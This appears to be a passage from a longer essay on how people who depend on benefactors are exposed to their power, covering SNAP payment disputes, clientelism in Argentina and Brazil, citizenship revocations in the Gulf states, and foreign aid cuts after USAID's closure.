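On 6 November Judge John McConnell in Rhode Island ordered full payment by the next day. Some states quickly sent out the money, but that night Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the Supreme Court paused his order while an appeals court considered it. Castanet's *States face uncertainty as Trump administration tries to reverse SNAP food payments* reports that the administration then told states to "undo" the full payments or face penalties, and froze Wisconsin's reimbursement. Connecticut's governor refused to take money back from 360,000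 residents. The appeals court left McConnell's order in place, but Jackson's pause still applied, and by 10 November millions of people elsewhere had received nothing for the month. The shutdown ended on 12 November with a law that funded the programme through September 2026.

The administration argued that McConnell had taken over spending decisions that belonged to Congress and the president. Even if McConnell's order was legally correct, it came too late for people who had needed groceries on 1 November. TRT World's *Judge orders Trump administration to deliver full food aid payments by Friday* calls the interruption the first major lapse in the programme's six decades, so recipients had good reason to think it reliable. Their conduct had nothing to do with the interruption, and none of them could have kept the payments coming by pleasing a caseworker, because the decision lay with politicians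 who were in dispute.

### Court rulings in 2026

In 2026 a judge ruled that the Trump administration could not stop recipients in five states from buying soda and sweets with food benefits (CBS News, *Trump administration can't block SNAP recipients in 5 states from buying soda*, 2026). On MacKay's definition, such a ban is paternalistic if the government imposes it for recipients' own good, without their consent, and because it distrusts their ability to choose, though he does not think paternalistic restrictions are always wrong. A limit on soda is much less threatening than a rule that requires people to keep quiet about politics, but recipients who want soda may reasonably resent both.

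In September 2026, a federal judge in Oregon rejected the department's guidance on immigrants. According to the attorney general's office of Minnesota, one of the states that sued, the court held that lawful permanent residents were still eligible for food benefits and that the government could not fine states for missing a retroactive deadline to remove them (*Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit against Trump Administration's illegal attempt*, 2026). The ruling protected people the statute still covered, but it could not restore benefits to the refugees and other immigrants whom Congress had excluded in July 2025.

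### Titmuss's defence of discretion

Some defenders of the welfare state thought Reich's remedy would make it worse at helping people. In *Welfare "Rights", Law and Discretion* (1971), the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss agreed that people should have rights to benefits, but argued that officials also needed discretion to respond to unusual needs. He was deputy chairman of the Supplementary Benefits Commission, which ran Britain's means-tested benefits and could make extra payments. He feared that trying to define every need in law would produce ever more detailed rules and endless disputes about them.

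Discretion can help when the rules don't cover a need. Suppose a child has an illness that means washing the sheets every day, and the family's washing machine breaks. If no rule mentions the illness, an official with discretion could still pay for a repair that afternoon, while an official without it might have to refuse, however sympathetic he was.

Critics of discretion usually reply that an official who can grant one family extra help can also refuse the next because he dislikes them, and they would find it hard to show that he had made a mistake. Extra payments may also go to people who know how to ask for them rather than to those with the greatest need. David Donnison, who became chairman of Britain's Supplementary Benefits Commission in 1975, came to favour clearer rules. By the late 1970s the Commission was making around a million one-off payments a year for exceptional needs, which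 suggested that many of those needs were not exceptional. A 1980 law replaced much of the Commission's discretion with regulations. But in 1988 the government set up a Social Fund in which officials again used discretion to decide many requests. They had to work within fixed local budgets, so a family's chances could depend on how much money its office had left.

Discretion is less dangerous when officials can use it only to add to a secure income. If a claimant has a right to $100 a week and an official may add $20, she risks $20 by quarrelling with him, whereas she would risk everything she lives on if he controlled the whole $120. The $20 might still matter to a poor family, but restricting officials to such additions keeps most of the flexibility Titmuss wanted while limiting the discretion over vital needs that worried Goodin.

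### Which complaints a legal right removes

A legal right deals best with one of the four complaints on the donor island, subjection to the person who hands out the money. After *Goldberg*, a New York welfare recipient could disagree with her caseworker and still expect to be paid until an impartial official had heard her. She was still subject to the conditions in the law, as James discovered, though the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions rules out some of the worst. These protections help a poor claimant only if she knows about them and can use them.

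A legal right to a benefit makes recipients less insecure, because an official's mistake or dislike is less likely to end their payments. Legislators can still abolish the benefit unless a constitution or an organized group of voters restrains them. If a benefits office wrongly cut off 2 per cent of recipients each year and hearings prevented half of those errors, the yearly risk would fall to 1 per cent. But if there were also a 3 per cent chance each year that the legislature would abolish the benefit, the combined risk would fall only from about 5 per cent to 4.

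The complaint that benefits create a debt of gratitude is much weaker when the benefit is a legal right, since nobody owes a clerk gratitude for paying what the law requires. Taxpayers may still believe they are being generous, as the comparison with charity in *Wyman* suggests, and recipients may come to believe it too. Although Nestor had paid Social Security taxes for nineteen years, the Court described his pension as a "noncontractual governmental benefit".

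A legal right to benefits helps least with the recipient's social standing. It lets her demand reasons from an official and openly contradict him, which makes the two of them more equal. But it does not stop her neighbours from looking down on her, and she may find it humiliating to prove that she is poor enough to qualify.

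## Patronage politics and the Gulf states

An American who loses a benefit can at least sue the officials who took it away. In many poorer democracies, local politicians hand out food, medicine and building materials themselves, and no court would enforce a claim to these goods. Political scientists call it clientelism when politicians give benefits to individuals in return for political support. Voters have some leverage in this arrangement because the politician needs their votes. The Persian Gulf monarchies give their citizens far more than a local politician could, and they depend much less on votes.

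### How a party can buy a secret vote

In *Perverse Accountability* (2005), the political scientist Susan Stokes tried to explain why parties in Argentina hand out food to voters who, if the ballot is secret, can take it and vote as they like. Voters in a democracy are supposed to judge parties by what they have done in office. Stokes called it perverse accountability when parties instead judge voters by how they voted, and reward or punish them for it.

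Parties learned how people voted mostly by knowing them. Organizers for the Peronists, the party that handed out the most, had often lived for years among the people they canvassed. One said you could tell that a neighbour had voted against the party if he couldn't look you in the eye on election day, which is almost exactly the situation Pettit's eyeball test rules out. Argentine parties also printed their own ballot papers, and another organizer described giving voters a ballot in the taxi to the polling station so that nobody else had time to hand them a different one. In a 2003 survey of 2,000 people in four provinces, 37 per cent thought party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted. Even if some were wrong, believing this gave them a reason to be careful.

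Stokes modelled the exchange as a game that the party and the voter expect to go on playing. If the party catches a voter cheating, it never gives her anything again. Organizers seem to have behaved like this. Asked about someone who took favours and then voted for another party, one replied, "He's dead. He died, forever." Rearranged slightly, Stokes's condition for a voter to comply is:

c ≤ λb, where λ = pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

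Here b is what the handout is worth to the voter, and c is how much she dislikes voting for the party, measured in the same units. p is the chance that the party detects a vote against it, and β is the value she puts on the next election's handout as a fraction of today's. The table assumes a handout worth $20 and a β of 0.9.

| Chance of detection (p) | λ | Greatest dislike a $20 handout can overcome |
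|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 5% | 0.31 | $6.21 |
| 30% | 0.73 | $14.59 |
| 100% | 0.90 | $18.00 |

Even a one-in-twenty chance of detection gives the party a fair amount of power, because a voter who is caught loses all later handouts. The model also implies that a party should concentrate on poor people who mildly prefer the other side, since its loyal supporters will vote for it anyway and its firm opponents won't sell their votes.

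Survey evidence partly supports this. For *Vote Buying in Argentina* (2004), Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes interviewed 1,920 people in three provinces shortly after the 2001 elections. Forty-four per cent said parties had given things out in their neighbourhood, including food, mattresses, medicine and chickens. Only 7 per cent of respondents, and 12 per cent of the poor, admitted receiving anything. Of the poor Peronists who had received something, about a quarter said it influenced their vote. Stokes found that people in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about each other, were more likely to report a handout.

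One of the more striking results is only weak evidence that handouts win votes. Brusco and her colleagues estimated that an average Peronist supporter had a 49 per cent chance of voting for the party's presidential candidate without a Peronist handout and a 66 per cent chance with one. But the survey asked about handouts in the 2001 campaign and votes in the 1999 election, because the question about the 2001 vote was left out by mistake. The handouts cannot have changed votes cast two years earlier, and the party may have been rewarding people who already supported it.

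### Water cisterns in north-east Brazil

Poor voters differ from richer ones in many ways, so it is hard to show from a survey that need itself makes people sell their votes. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) tested this by reducing need for a randomly chosen group in the dry interior of north-east Brazil, where people often ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment. Politicians granted about half of these requests. In the year after the 2012 local elections, 3.9 per cent of people in the comparison group, whose need had not been reduced, got help from a politician in office, and only 0.4 per cent got help from one out of office.

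The trial covered 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water, in 425 clusters of neighbours. The researchers chose 189 clusters by lot, and a Brazilian charity set out to build a concrete cistern for every participating household in them. Each cistern cost about $1,000, collected rain from the roof and held up to 16,000 litres. Local politicians had no say in who got one. Because of delays, only two-thirds of the chosen households had a cistern by the end of 2012, and a fifth of the households in the other clusters had obtained one elsewhere. The researchers compared the groups as originally drawn, which probably understates the effect of having a cistern.

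In the comparison group, 17.7 per cent of people asked a politician for a private benefit in a given year. The cisterns reduced this share by 3 percentage points, or 17 per cent. The reduction was 10.9 points among people who had talked to a local politician at least monthly before the campaign, and close to zero among everyone else. Requests for things other than water also fell.

Votes were harder to measure. Brazil assigns each voter to a particular electronic voting machine and publishes each machine's totals, so the researchers could compare machines in the same polling place that happened to serve different numbers of people from the chosen households. They estimated that being chosen for a cistern made someone 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 6 points, and depends on adjustments for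 relatives and neighbours whom the survey missed. But challengers gained about as many votes as mayors lost, and turnout hardly changed.

Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, reproduced the main results but found that the difference between people with and without close ties to politicians disappeared under a stricter definition of close ties. Bobonis and colleagues replied with further analyses using a stricter definition, which Ma and colleagues found convincing.

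Cisterns made households less thirsty as well as less reliant on the mayor, so the trial does not cleanly separate dependence from deprivation. Recipients also reported better health and fewer symptoms of depression. A better test would give some households a cistern and others the same amount of water each month at the mayor's discretion. Still, cistern recipients thought no worse of their mayor's honesty or competence than other people did. That makes it more likely that some had been voting for him because they might need him, and stopped when they needed him less. The charity was a benefactor too, but it gave each cistern outright and could not turn off the water.

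### What clients get from the exchange

Many clients would not recognize themselves as victims. The sociologist Javier Auyero studied a poor settlement in greater Buenos Aires in the 1990s for *Poor People's Politics* (2000). People close to a Peronist organizer spoke of her as a friend who got them medicine and cared about them. They went to rallies out of gratitude and did not think anyone had bought their support. People further from the organizers were more likely to call the same arrangement manipulation.

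Clients also bargain. One organizer in Stokes's study had ten bags of food for about forty voters and gave them to the people who complained most. In Brazil, nearly half of those surveyed publicly declared support for a candidate, for instance with a flag on the house or a sticker on their clothes, and this was more common where the drought was worse. Bobonis and colleagues compare the arrangement to insurance, with the vote as the premium and a request for medicine as a claim, and it may be a sensible choice for someone with no savings or other insurance.

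But the politicians who provide this insurance can influence how badly people need it. In the economic model that Bobonis and colleagues build on, politicians who profit from private favours undermine public programmes that would make the favours unnecessary. A voter can then be right to value her mayor's help and still be worse off because mayors govern this way. In the trial, some clients asked for less help once they had their own water, which suggests that they valued the help more than the relationship. Most people with close ties to politicians would probably have told an interviewer otherwise during a drought.

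### Punishing whole districts in Mexico

A party that controls the national budget can punish voters without finding out how any of them voted. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 and held regular elections throughout. According to the Hoover Institution, local governments got 80 per cent of their money from higher levels of government, and the PRI withheld central funds from places that elected the opposition. If a town had a budget of 100 million pesos and the centre withheld half of its contribution, the town would have 60 million left. Everyone there would have worse roads and schools, including people who had voted for the PRI.

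Beatriz Magaloni studied this system in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), drawing partly on the grants that PRONASOL, an anti-poverty programme, made to more than 2,400 municipalities between 1989 and 1994. She argued that the PRI used such money to keep wavering municipalities from defecting and to punish those that already had. The threat could work even if most Mexicans wanted the PRI out, because each municipality had to decide without knowing whether enough others would defect too. A municipality that defected alone would lose its money and still have a PRI government in the capital.

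In Emerson's terms, the opposition needed a coalition of towns. Magaloni found that richer places tended to defect first, since they could better afford the loss. By the late 1990s the central government was distributing much more local money by formula, which left the PRI less to distribute at its discretion, and the party lost the presidency in 2000. Senegal's Socialist Party, which Magaloni lists among similar regimes, also lost power in 2000 after governing for forty years, so control of the budget can keep a party in office for decades without making its position secure.

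### The rentier state

Mexican governments still had to tax people. *The Rentier State* (1987), edited by the economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, examines governments that hardly needed to. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, such as oil, that takes few people to produce and is sold to foreigners. Luciani contrasted "production states", which tax a domestic economy and so need it to prosper, with "allocation states", which mostly distribute money from abroad. Foreign aid can put a government in a similar position, and income from AI systems might one day do so, though no state lives on it now.

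The political argument is that a government that takes little from its citizens gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends. Luciani also thought that a citizen of an allocation state who wants more usually does better to seek a better place in the existing system than to join others in trying to change it. A young man who wants a government job, for example, will ask an uncle in the ministry for help before he turns to a political party. His position resembles that of clients in Argentina, except that the government doesn't need his vote.

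Citizens of the Gulf states receive a great deal from their governments. In Kuwait, the state provides free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and petrol, interest-free housing loans, and allowances for students and some widows. About four-fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the government. None of the Gulf monarchies has yet taxed its citizens' wages.

Governments raised this spending sharply when uprisings began in Tunisia and Egypt. In January 2011 Kuwait announced 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) for every citizen and free basic foods for over a year, which it presented as a celebration of national anniversaries. Saudi Arabia announced packages worth about $130 billion in February and March, including 500,000 homes and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Part of the money therefore went to people who could suppress protests, which makes it hard to tell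 how much the spending made everyone else content.

On 11 February 2011, Bahrain promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650. Mass protests still began three days later. The payment did not address the complaints of many Bahrainis, especially from the Shia majority, that the Sunni monarchy discriminated against them in jobs and housing and gave their representatives little power.

### Dismissals and lost citizenship in Bahrain

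After Bahrain's government crushed the protests in March 2011, employers dismissed many people who had taken part or gone on strike. The king then appointed a commission of inquiry under the lawyer Cherif Bassiouni, which reported that November that more than 2,000 public-sector workers and more than 2,400 private-sector workers had been dismissed, many in retaliation for the protests. Some of the largest private-sector dismissals were at companies in which the state had a big stake. Universities also expelled hundreds of students. Most workers eventually got jobs back after pressure from trade unions and the International Labour Organization, although some complained that they returned to worse posts.

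A government that revokes someone's citizenship can end nearly every benefit at once, whereas a Bahraini dismissed from his job could still send his children to a state school. In November 2012 Bahrain revoked the citizenship of 31 people, including former members of parliament and activists abroad, on grounds of state security. Rights groups had counted nearly 1,000 cases by 2019. Many involved terrorism convictions, often after trials that the same groups considered unfair, though some of those who lost their citizenship had joined armed groups. The king restored citizenship to 551 people in April 2019. They had reason to be relieved, but he could still revoke it again.

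### Kuwait since 2024

Kuwait has granted citizenship to win political support, and has also taken it away. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how a member of the ruling family, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, registered many Bedouins as "citizens by origin", a category with full political rights, to create loyal voters. The share of Bedouins among voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. Officials also sometimes sold citizenship. In one story told to the magazine, a stateless shepherd gave an official three sheep and received another man's file with the shepherd's photograph on it.

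Kuwait's government says it is now correcting such frauds by revoking citizenship. The campaign began in March 2024, and in May the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. By 15 April 2026 the monitoring group Newsroom Initiative had counted 71,059 revocations in the official gazette, equal to 4.6 per cent of Kuwaiti citizens. An academic interviewed by New Lines Magazine estimated that the revocations could affect 250,000 to 300,000 people, or 16 to 19 per cent of citizens, including wives, children and grandchildren who held citizenship through those named.

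Other totals are lower. The interior minister said in August 2025 that the number was close to 50,000, and The New Arab's *Who truly belongs?* (2026) put it at over 35,000 in January. The government has stopped publishing overall totals, so the differences are hard to resolve. Revocations continued after the April count. Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026) reports 1,266 in late April, and The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports another 2,192 in June, for which the gazette gave no specific legal grounds. Adding these to the Newsroom Initiative's figure gives about 74,500, but the lists may not all count dependants the same way, and the sum leaves out other decrees.

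Most of these people do not seem to have lost their citizenship for opposing the government. The largest known group is women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. The Newsroom Initiative estimated that 31,703 of them lost citizenship in the two months to 8 February 2025. They had acquired it legally, and many had given up another nationality to do so. The government also revoked the citizenship of children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, and of people naturalized for exceptional services, including a well-known singer and an actor. Others were accused of forgery or of secretly holding a second nationality.

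There are far fewer political cases, but they are easier to trace to what somebody said or did. Hakim al-Mutairi, who founded an Islamist party and lives in Turkey, was among the first to lose his citizenship. In May 2026 the government revoked the citizenship of Fawaz al-Kathiri's 70-year-old father. Al-Kathiri, an exiled opponent, had already lost his own. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026), he said that his father was neither a forger nor a dual national and had lost his citizenship only because they were related. In July a critic named al-Hussainan took an appeal to the Kuwaiti embassy in London, asking the emir for justice for herself and relatives in Kuwait. The Centre's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* reports that she learned the same evening of a decision to revoke her citizenship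 too.

A government can frighten people even when it doesn't choose most of its targets for their opinions. Many of the women who lost citizenship agreed to speak to New Lines Magazine and then withdrew, or asked the magazine to delete what they had said. The interior minister had announced that women in their position would get privileges back only "if their security file is clean". One woman who did speak had been living on a state allowance for widows and housewives, and no longer knew how she would pay her rent. She insisted on her absolute loyalty to Kuwait and may well have meant it, but she would have had reason to say so even if she didn't.

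Private individuals now also hold some of this power. In March 2024 officials opened a telephone line for reporting suspected forgers. New Lines Magazine reported on a man who had grown up under the identity of an employer's dead son. After the employer died, his real sons repeatedly demanded thousands of dinars from the man to keep quiet. When a benefit depends on an official's decision, anyone who can persuade the official to investigate can have it taken away.

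Kuwaiti citizens have sometimes wanted to share the state's wealth with fewer people. A television channel that campaigned against naturalized tribes before 2010 accused their members of trying to seize Kuwait's wealth. Some politicians later proposed letting judges decide on revocations of citizenship, and a pressure group of established citizens helped defeat the proposal because it would have limited politicians' power. When a state divides a fixed income among its citizens, each gains if another loses citizenship. If Kuwait spent the same sum on citizens after removing 16 per cent of them, those who remained would get about 19 per cent more each. The government has not given this as its reason for revoking citizenship, and it may have cared more about defeating the opposition than about the money.

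### Whether oil income weakens democracy

The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before they had oil, so their politics today is not enough to establish how oil affected them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested the link between oil and democracy using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they had already been. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending, more money for security forces, and slower growth of the kinds of work and education that tend to encourage democracy.

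Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons may confuse the effect of oil with that of other differences between countries. Suppose a monarchy scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a neighbour without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowers the score by six points, but the monarchy's score did not change. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used records going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. They also compared changes in oil producers with changes in other countries in the same region, in case oil had prevented a change that would otherwise have come. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests resources appeared to make them more democratic.

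Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers had less to spend. Then governments took over the industry. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, Ross and Andersen found that oil had a harmful effect after about 1980.

This reply is fairly persuasive, because the rentier argument is about money that a government controls, not oil in the ground or money in a foreign company's accounts. The evidence suggests that oil has helped existing autocracies survive since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies, and Norway is an obvious counterexample. The evidence also doesn't show that these autocracies survive because their citizens depend on them for benefits such as free electricity. Rulers can also spend oil money on soldiers, and fear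 of those soldiers may keep people from protesting whether or not they receive benefits.

### Cuts that citizens resisted

Gulf rulers have found it difficult to cut benefits when oil prices fall, which suggests that their citizens are not entirely in their power. In September 2016 Saudi Arabia cancelled bonuses and allowances for state employees, who made up most working Saudis. Many people complained, and anonymous accounts online called for demonstrations on 21 April 2017. Few people turned up, since the police were out in force. The next day King Salman restored the allowances. Officials said the state's finances had improved, which was true, but the timing suggests that discontent also mattered.

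In Kuwait, oil workers went on strike for three days in April 2016 over planned changes to their pay, and production fell by more than half. That same month, parliament exempted citizens' homes from higher electricity prices. The strikers could stop the oil income everyone else lived on, and members of parliament wanted to be re-elected. A Kuwaiti widow with a state allowance had neither kind of leverage herself, though she got the same cheap electricity.

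Public resistance to cuts has limits. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced oil income, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent and ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance, and it kept both measures despite complaints. Rulers seem to worry about what citizens as a group will tolerate, which protects large shared benefits better than it protects any one person. The Saudi government could, for example, restore every teacher's allowance and still dismiss a teacher who had called for a demonstration.

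### Residents outside the bargain

Most people who live in the smaller Gulf states are not citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and about two-thirds of Kuwait's. They do most of the work in private firms and homes, but they have no claim to the citizens' grants, houses or government jobs. In 2011, Kuwait gave 1,000 dinars to each of its roughly 1.1 million citizens. The same money shared among all of its roughly 3.5 million residents would have been about 314 dinars each, so the gift could be generous partly because so few people qualified for it.

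Migrant workers depend on their employers in a way that citizens do not. Gulf citizens who depend on the state can also be employers with this power over a migrant worker. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on a particular employer, who could report the worker as a runaway for leaving. Several governments, most notably Qatar's in 2020, have made it easier to change jobs, but domestic workers in particular still find it hard to leave an abusive household.

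Migrants can return to their own countries, an option some former citizens lack. An Indian builder who loses his job in Kuwait can go home, although he may still be in debt to the agent who recruited him. A woman who gave up her Saudi nationality to become Kuwaiti may have no country to return to if Kuwait revokes her citizenship. One such woman, whose citizenship had been revoked, kept telling New Lines Magazine that perhaps the government would give it back.

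## Foreign aid and donor control

Many poorer governments rely on foreign donors to fund much of their ministries' work. A patient at a public clinic may depend on a health minister who depends on a president or parliament abroad. The patient has no vote in the donor country, so she can influence only the minister.

### The accountability argument

The economist Angus Deaton argues that aid weakens even that hold. The case he made in *The Great Escape* (2013) has roughly four steps:

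1. A government needs money, and it is hard to tax people who strongly object to paying.
2. Taxpayers can therefore ask for something in return, such as a parliament or better schools.
3. A government that gets most of its money from donors needs less tax, so it has less reason to listen to taxpayers.
4. It listens to the donors instead, who live elsewhere and don't use its schools.

Deaton concludes that such a state "can safely ignore the demands of its own citizens".

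Suppose two governments each spend $1 billion a year. One raises $900 million in tax and the other $400 million, and donors pay the rest. If taxpayers angry about a corrupt minister withhold a tenth of what they owe, the first government loses $90 million and the second $40 million. If donors withhold a tenth, the first loses $10 million and the second $60 million. In Emerson's terms, the second government depends more on its donors than on its taxpayers. The theory of the rentier state rests on similar reasoning about oil revenue, although donors can also attach conditions to their aid.

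In an article that Proto Thema reprinted, Deaton accepts that many people are alive because of aid, particularly health aid. But he thinks donors fail to hold governments to account in practice. In *Angus Deaton makes the case against aid (and you get to vote)*, he describes donors and governments as co-dependent and says citizens without a voice bear most of the harm.

Todd Moss, Gunilla Pettersson and Nicolas van de Walle made a more cautious version of the argument in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?* (2006), shortly after rich countries promised to double aid to Africa. They were concerned that large amounts of aid over many years could weaken the institutions donors hoped to strengthen, because a government that does not need its citizens' approval has little incentive to build competent ministries and tax offices.

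### Tests of the argument

The evidence on how aid affects tax revenue is mixed. In 2003, economists at the International Monetary Fund found that grants tended to be associated with lower tax revenue and cheap loans with higher revenue. Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey (2011) studied 82 developing countries between 1970 and 2005 and found some evidence that aid had been associated with higher revenue since the 1980s. Donors often pressed governments to reform their taxes, which may explain the difference.

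Researchers also disagree about how aid affects political institutions. In *The Curse of Aid* (2008), Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared 108 countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that those receiving more aid relative to their economies became less democratic. Arthur Goldsmith's *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* (2001) had found no negative link between aid and measures of democracy and economic freedom there, and some evidence of a small positive one. Thad Dunning reanalysed Goldsmith's data in 2004 and found that the positive link with democracy appeared only after the Cold War. He argued that donors before then could not credibly threaten a government that might turn to the Soviet Union.

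All these comparisons have trouble separating cause from effect. Aid will seem to have damaged a country's institutions if donors send more money after a war has wrecked them, and it will seem to have caused elections if donors reward a country for holding them. Researchers look for changes in aid that had nothing to do with the recipient's politics, but these are hard to find. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Nobel Prize in Economics and the Dangers of Foreign Aid* describes an influential cross-country result about aid that did not hold after small changes to the data, and recommends more careful measurement at a smaller scale.

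Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak studied a sanitation programme in Bangladesh that chose villages and households at random. Local politicians spent more time in villages that the programme had reached, and residents gave them some credit for the programme. That credit disappeared when researchers told residents who had provided the help. When a public lottery decided which households got subsidies, winners gave politicians no more credit than losers did.

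Other studies test whether people think less of a state when foreigners pay for its services. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters told some respondents in a national survey in Bangladesh that the United States had funded a health project. Those respondents became more confident in their local authorities. Robert Blair and Philip Roessler (2021) combined surveys, experiments and behavioural games in Liberia with data from six African countries. Contrary to their expectations, they found little sign that aid made people less willing to pay tax and accept the state's authority, and some signs that it made them more willing.

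These results count against the idea that donor-funded clinics make the state look useless. They do less to refute Deaton, who is concerned with how governments behave. A minister who gets credit for a clinic that donors paid for may feel even less pressure to build one. *Aid, accountability and institution building in Ethiopia* credits $40 billion of aid over two decades with reducing destitution and making the state more capable, but argues that it also strengthened a narrow ruling elite and weakened independent organizations. The accountability argument therefore seems to describe a real danger in some countries, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

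### Why conditions often failed

Donors have often failed to get the policies they wanted, which suggests that governments did not simply answer to them. From the 1980s, the World Bank and other lenders made their money conditional on long lists of reforms, such as lower tariffs and the sale of state firms. Governments often agreed and then did not comply. The economist Paul Collier observed that Kenya had taken World Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined 220 reform programmes and found that success depended on domestic politics, such as whether the government was elected. The Bank's own efforts, including the number of conditions it set, made no clear difference.

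A donor that cares about the people it helps finds it hard to carry out a threat to withhold aid. Suppose it offers $100 million for clinics if a government closes a loss-making state firm. The donor values the clinics at $130 million and the reform at $50 million. The government would lose political support it values at $40 million by closing the firm, so it would comply if it believed that refusing meant losing the aid. But once the government has refused, the donor still does better by spending the $100 million on clinics it values at $130 million than by keeping the money. A government that expects this has no reason to close the firm.

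Donors also had less admirable reasons to keep paying. Aid officials may lose money from next year's budget if they don't spend this year's, and lenders wanted governments to be able to repay old loans. Deaton points out that the United States has given aid to governments that supported its "war on terror". Svensson found in 2003 that the share of promised money a country received hardly depended on how well it carried out its promised reforms. He proposed that donors set aside one sum for a group of countries and divide it later according to results. In the example, the donor could then move its $100 million to a second country that had reformed and get $180 million of value there, so its threat would be believable.

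Dependence therefore does not always give the benefactor control. The recipient government had leverage because the donor wanted to give, much as a child has some power over a loving parent. But the clinics' patients could not use this leverage themselves. Their need for treatment made the donor reluctant to stop giving, and the government gained from that reluctance.

Some donor threats worked. Donors suspended new aid to Kenya in November 1991, and President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalize opposition parties within weeks. Kenyans had been protesting too, so the suspension was not the only pressure on him. The end of the Cold War had made the donors' threat easier to believe, which is consistent with Dunning's argument.

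### The closure of USAID

A recipient government has leverage over a donor only while the donor wants to keep giving. The United States provided about 30 per cent of the world's development aid in 2024 (HealthDay, *Slashed Foreign Aid May Cost 9.4 Million Lives by 2030, Study Says*, 2026). Much of the US aid went through the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 5,200 of the agency's roughly 6,200 contracts, or 83 per cent (OPB, 2025). A later list sent to Congress showed 5,341 programmes ended and 898 kept (Devex, *Which USAID-funded food and agriculture programs were cut?*). The administration effectively closed the agency on 1 July and moved what remained to the State Department.

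The share of money lost immediately was much smaller than the share of contracts cancelled. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that more than three-quarters of the money committed to the five largest cancelled awards had already been paid out. Officials also reversed some cancellations, partly under pressure from Congress. The center later compared USAID spending in the year to September 2025 with the year before. The last column of the table shows the fall in commitments to future spending.

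| Country | 2024 spending ($m) | 2025 spending ($m) | Fall in spending | Fall in new commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 622 | 265 | 57% | 94% |
| Somalia | 757 | 388 | 49% | 62% |
| DR Congo | 1,196 | 693 | 42% | 68% |
| South Sudan | 786 | 466 | 41% | 64% |
| South Africa | 285 | 186 | 35% | 53% |
| Ukraine | 5,413 | 5,215 | 4% | 22% |
| All countries | 32,482 | 24,968 | 23% | 43% |

About three months of the 2025 figures fall before the cuts began, and they leave out some American aid that other departments managed.

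A country's exposure to aid cuts depends on how much it relied on the money and whether it can replace it. Liberia faced the largest cut relative to its economy, an estimated 2.59 per cent of national income according to the Center for Global Development. Many low-income African countries had relied on donors for more than 90 per cent of their response to HIV (Olugbode 2026, *Global HIV Response Falters as Funding Cuts Raise Fears of Resurgence*). South Africa lost more than three-quarters of its USAID awards under PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme (CSIS, *Examining Impacts, Capabilities, and Opportunities*). But its government was richer than most and promised extra money to keep people on treatment.

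### Projected deaths

The most widely quoted projection, from a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, is more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (UCLA Fielding School of Public Health, *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths*). The researchers assumed that USAID funding would fall by 83 per cent, the share of contracts cancelled, but spending then fell by far less. They stressed that the toll could drop quickly if funding recovered (Fortune, 2025).

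*One year on from dismantling of USAID* (Kent, 2026) describes a later study covering all donors and 93 countries. The study projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030, compared with keeping aid at its 2023 level, and 22.6 million if the cuts deepen. The lower figure is based on aid continuing to fall by 10.6 per cent a year after 2025. Five such years would leave aid at about 57 per cent of its 2025 level, so much of the projected toll depends on decisions donors have not yet made.

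The Center for Global Development (2025) used a simpler method for a single year. It divided the money cut by the estimated cost of saving a life, which was $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. Health spending fell by $3.1 billion from 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths, and humanitarian spending fell by $1.9 billion, which implies another 109,000. Using 2023 as the baseline instead roughly halves the total, to about 510,000. The method assumes that officials cut good and bad programmes alike and that nobody else replaces the money.

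### What had happened by late 2026

Early in 2025, as many as 3.7 million people may have lost HIV drugs supplied through PEPFAR. By September coverage had roughly recovered, because officials put the remaining money into drugs and some governments paid for more themselves. The Center for Global Development concluded that deaths in that fiscal year were probably much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian emergencies.

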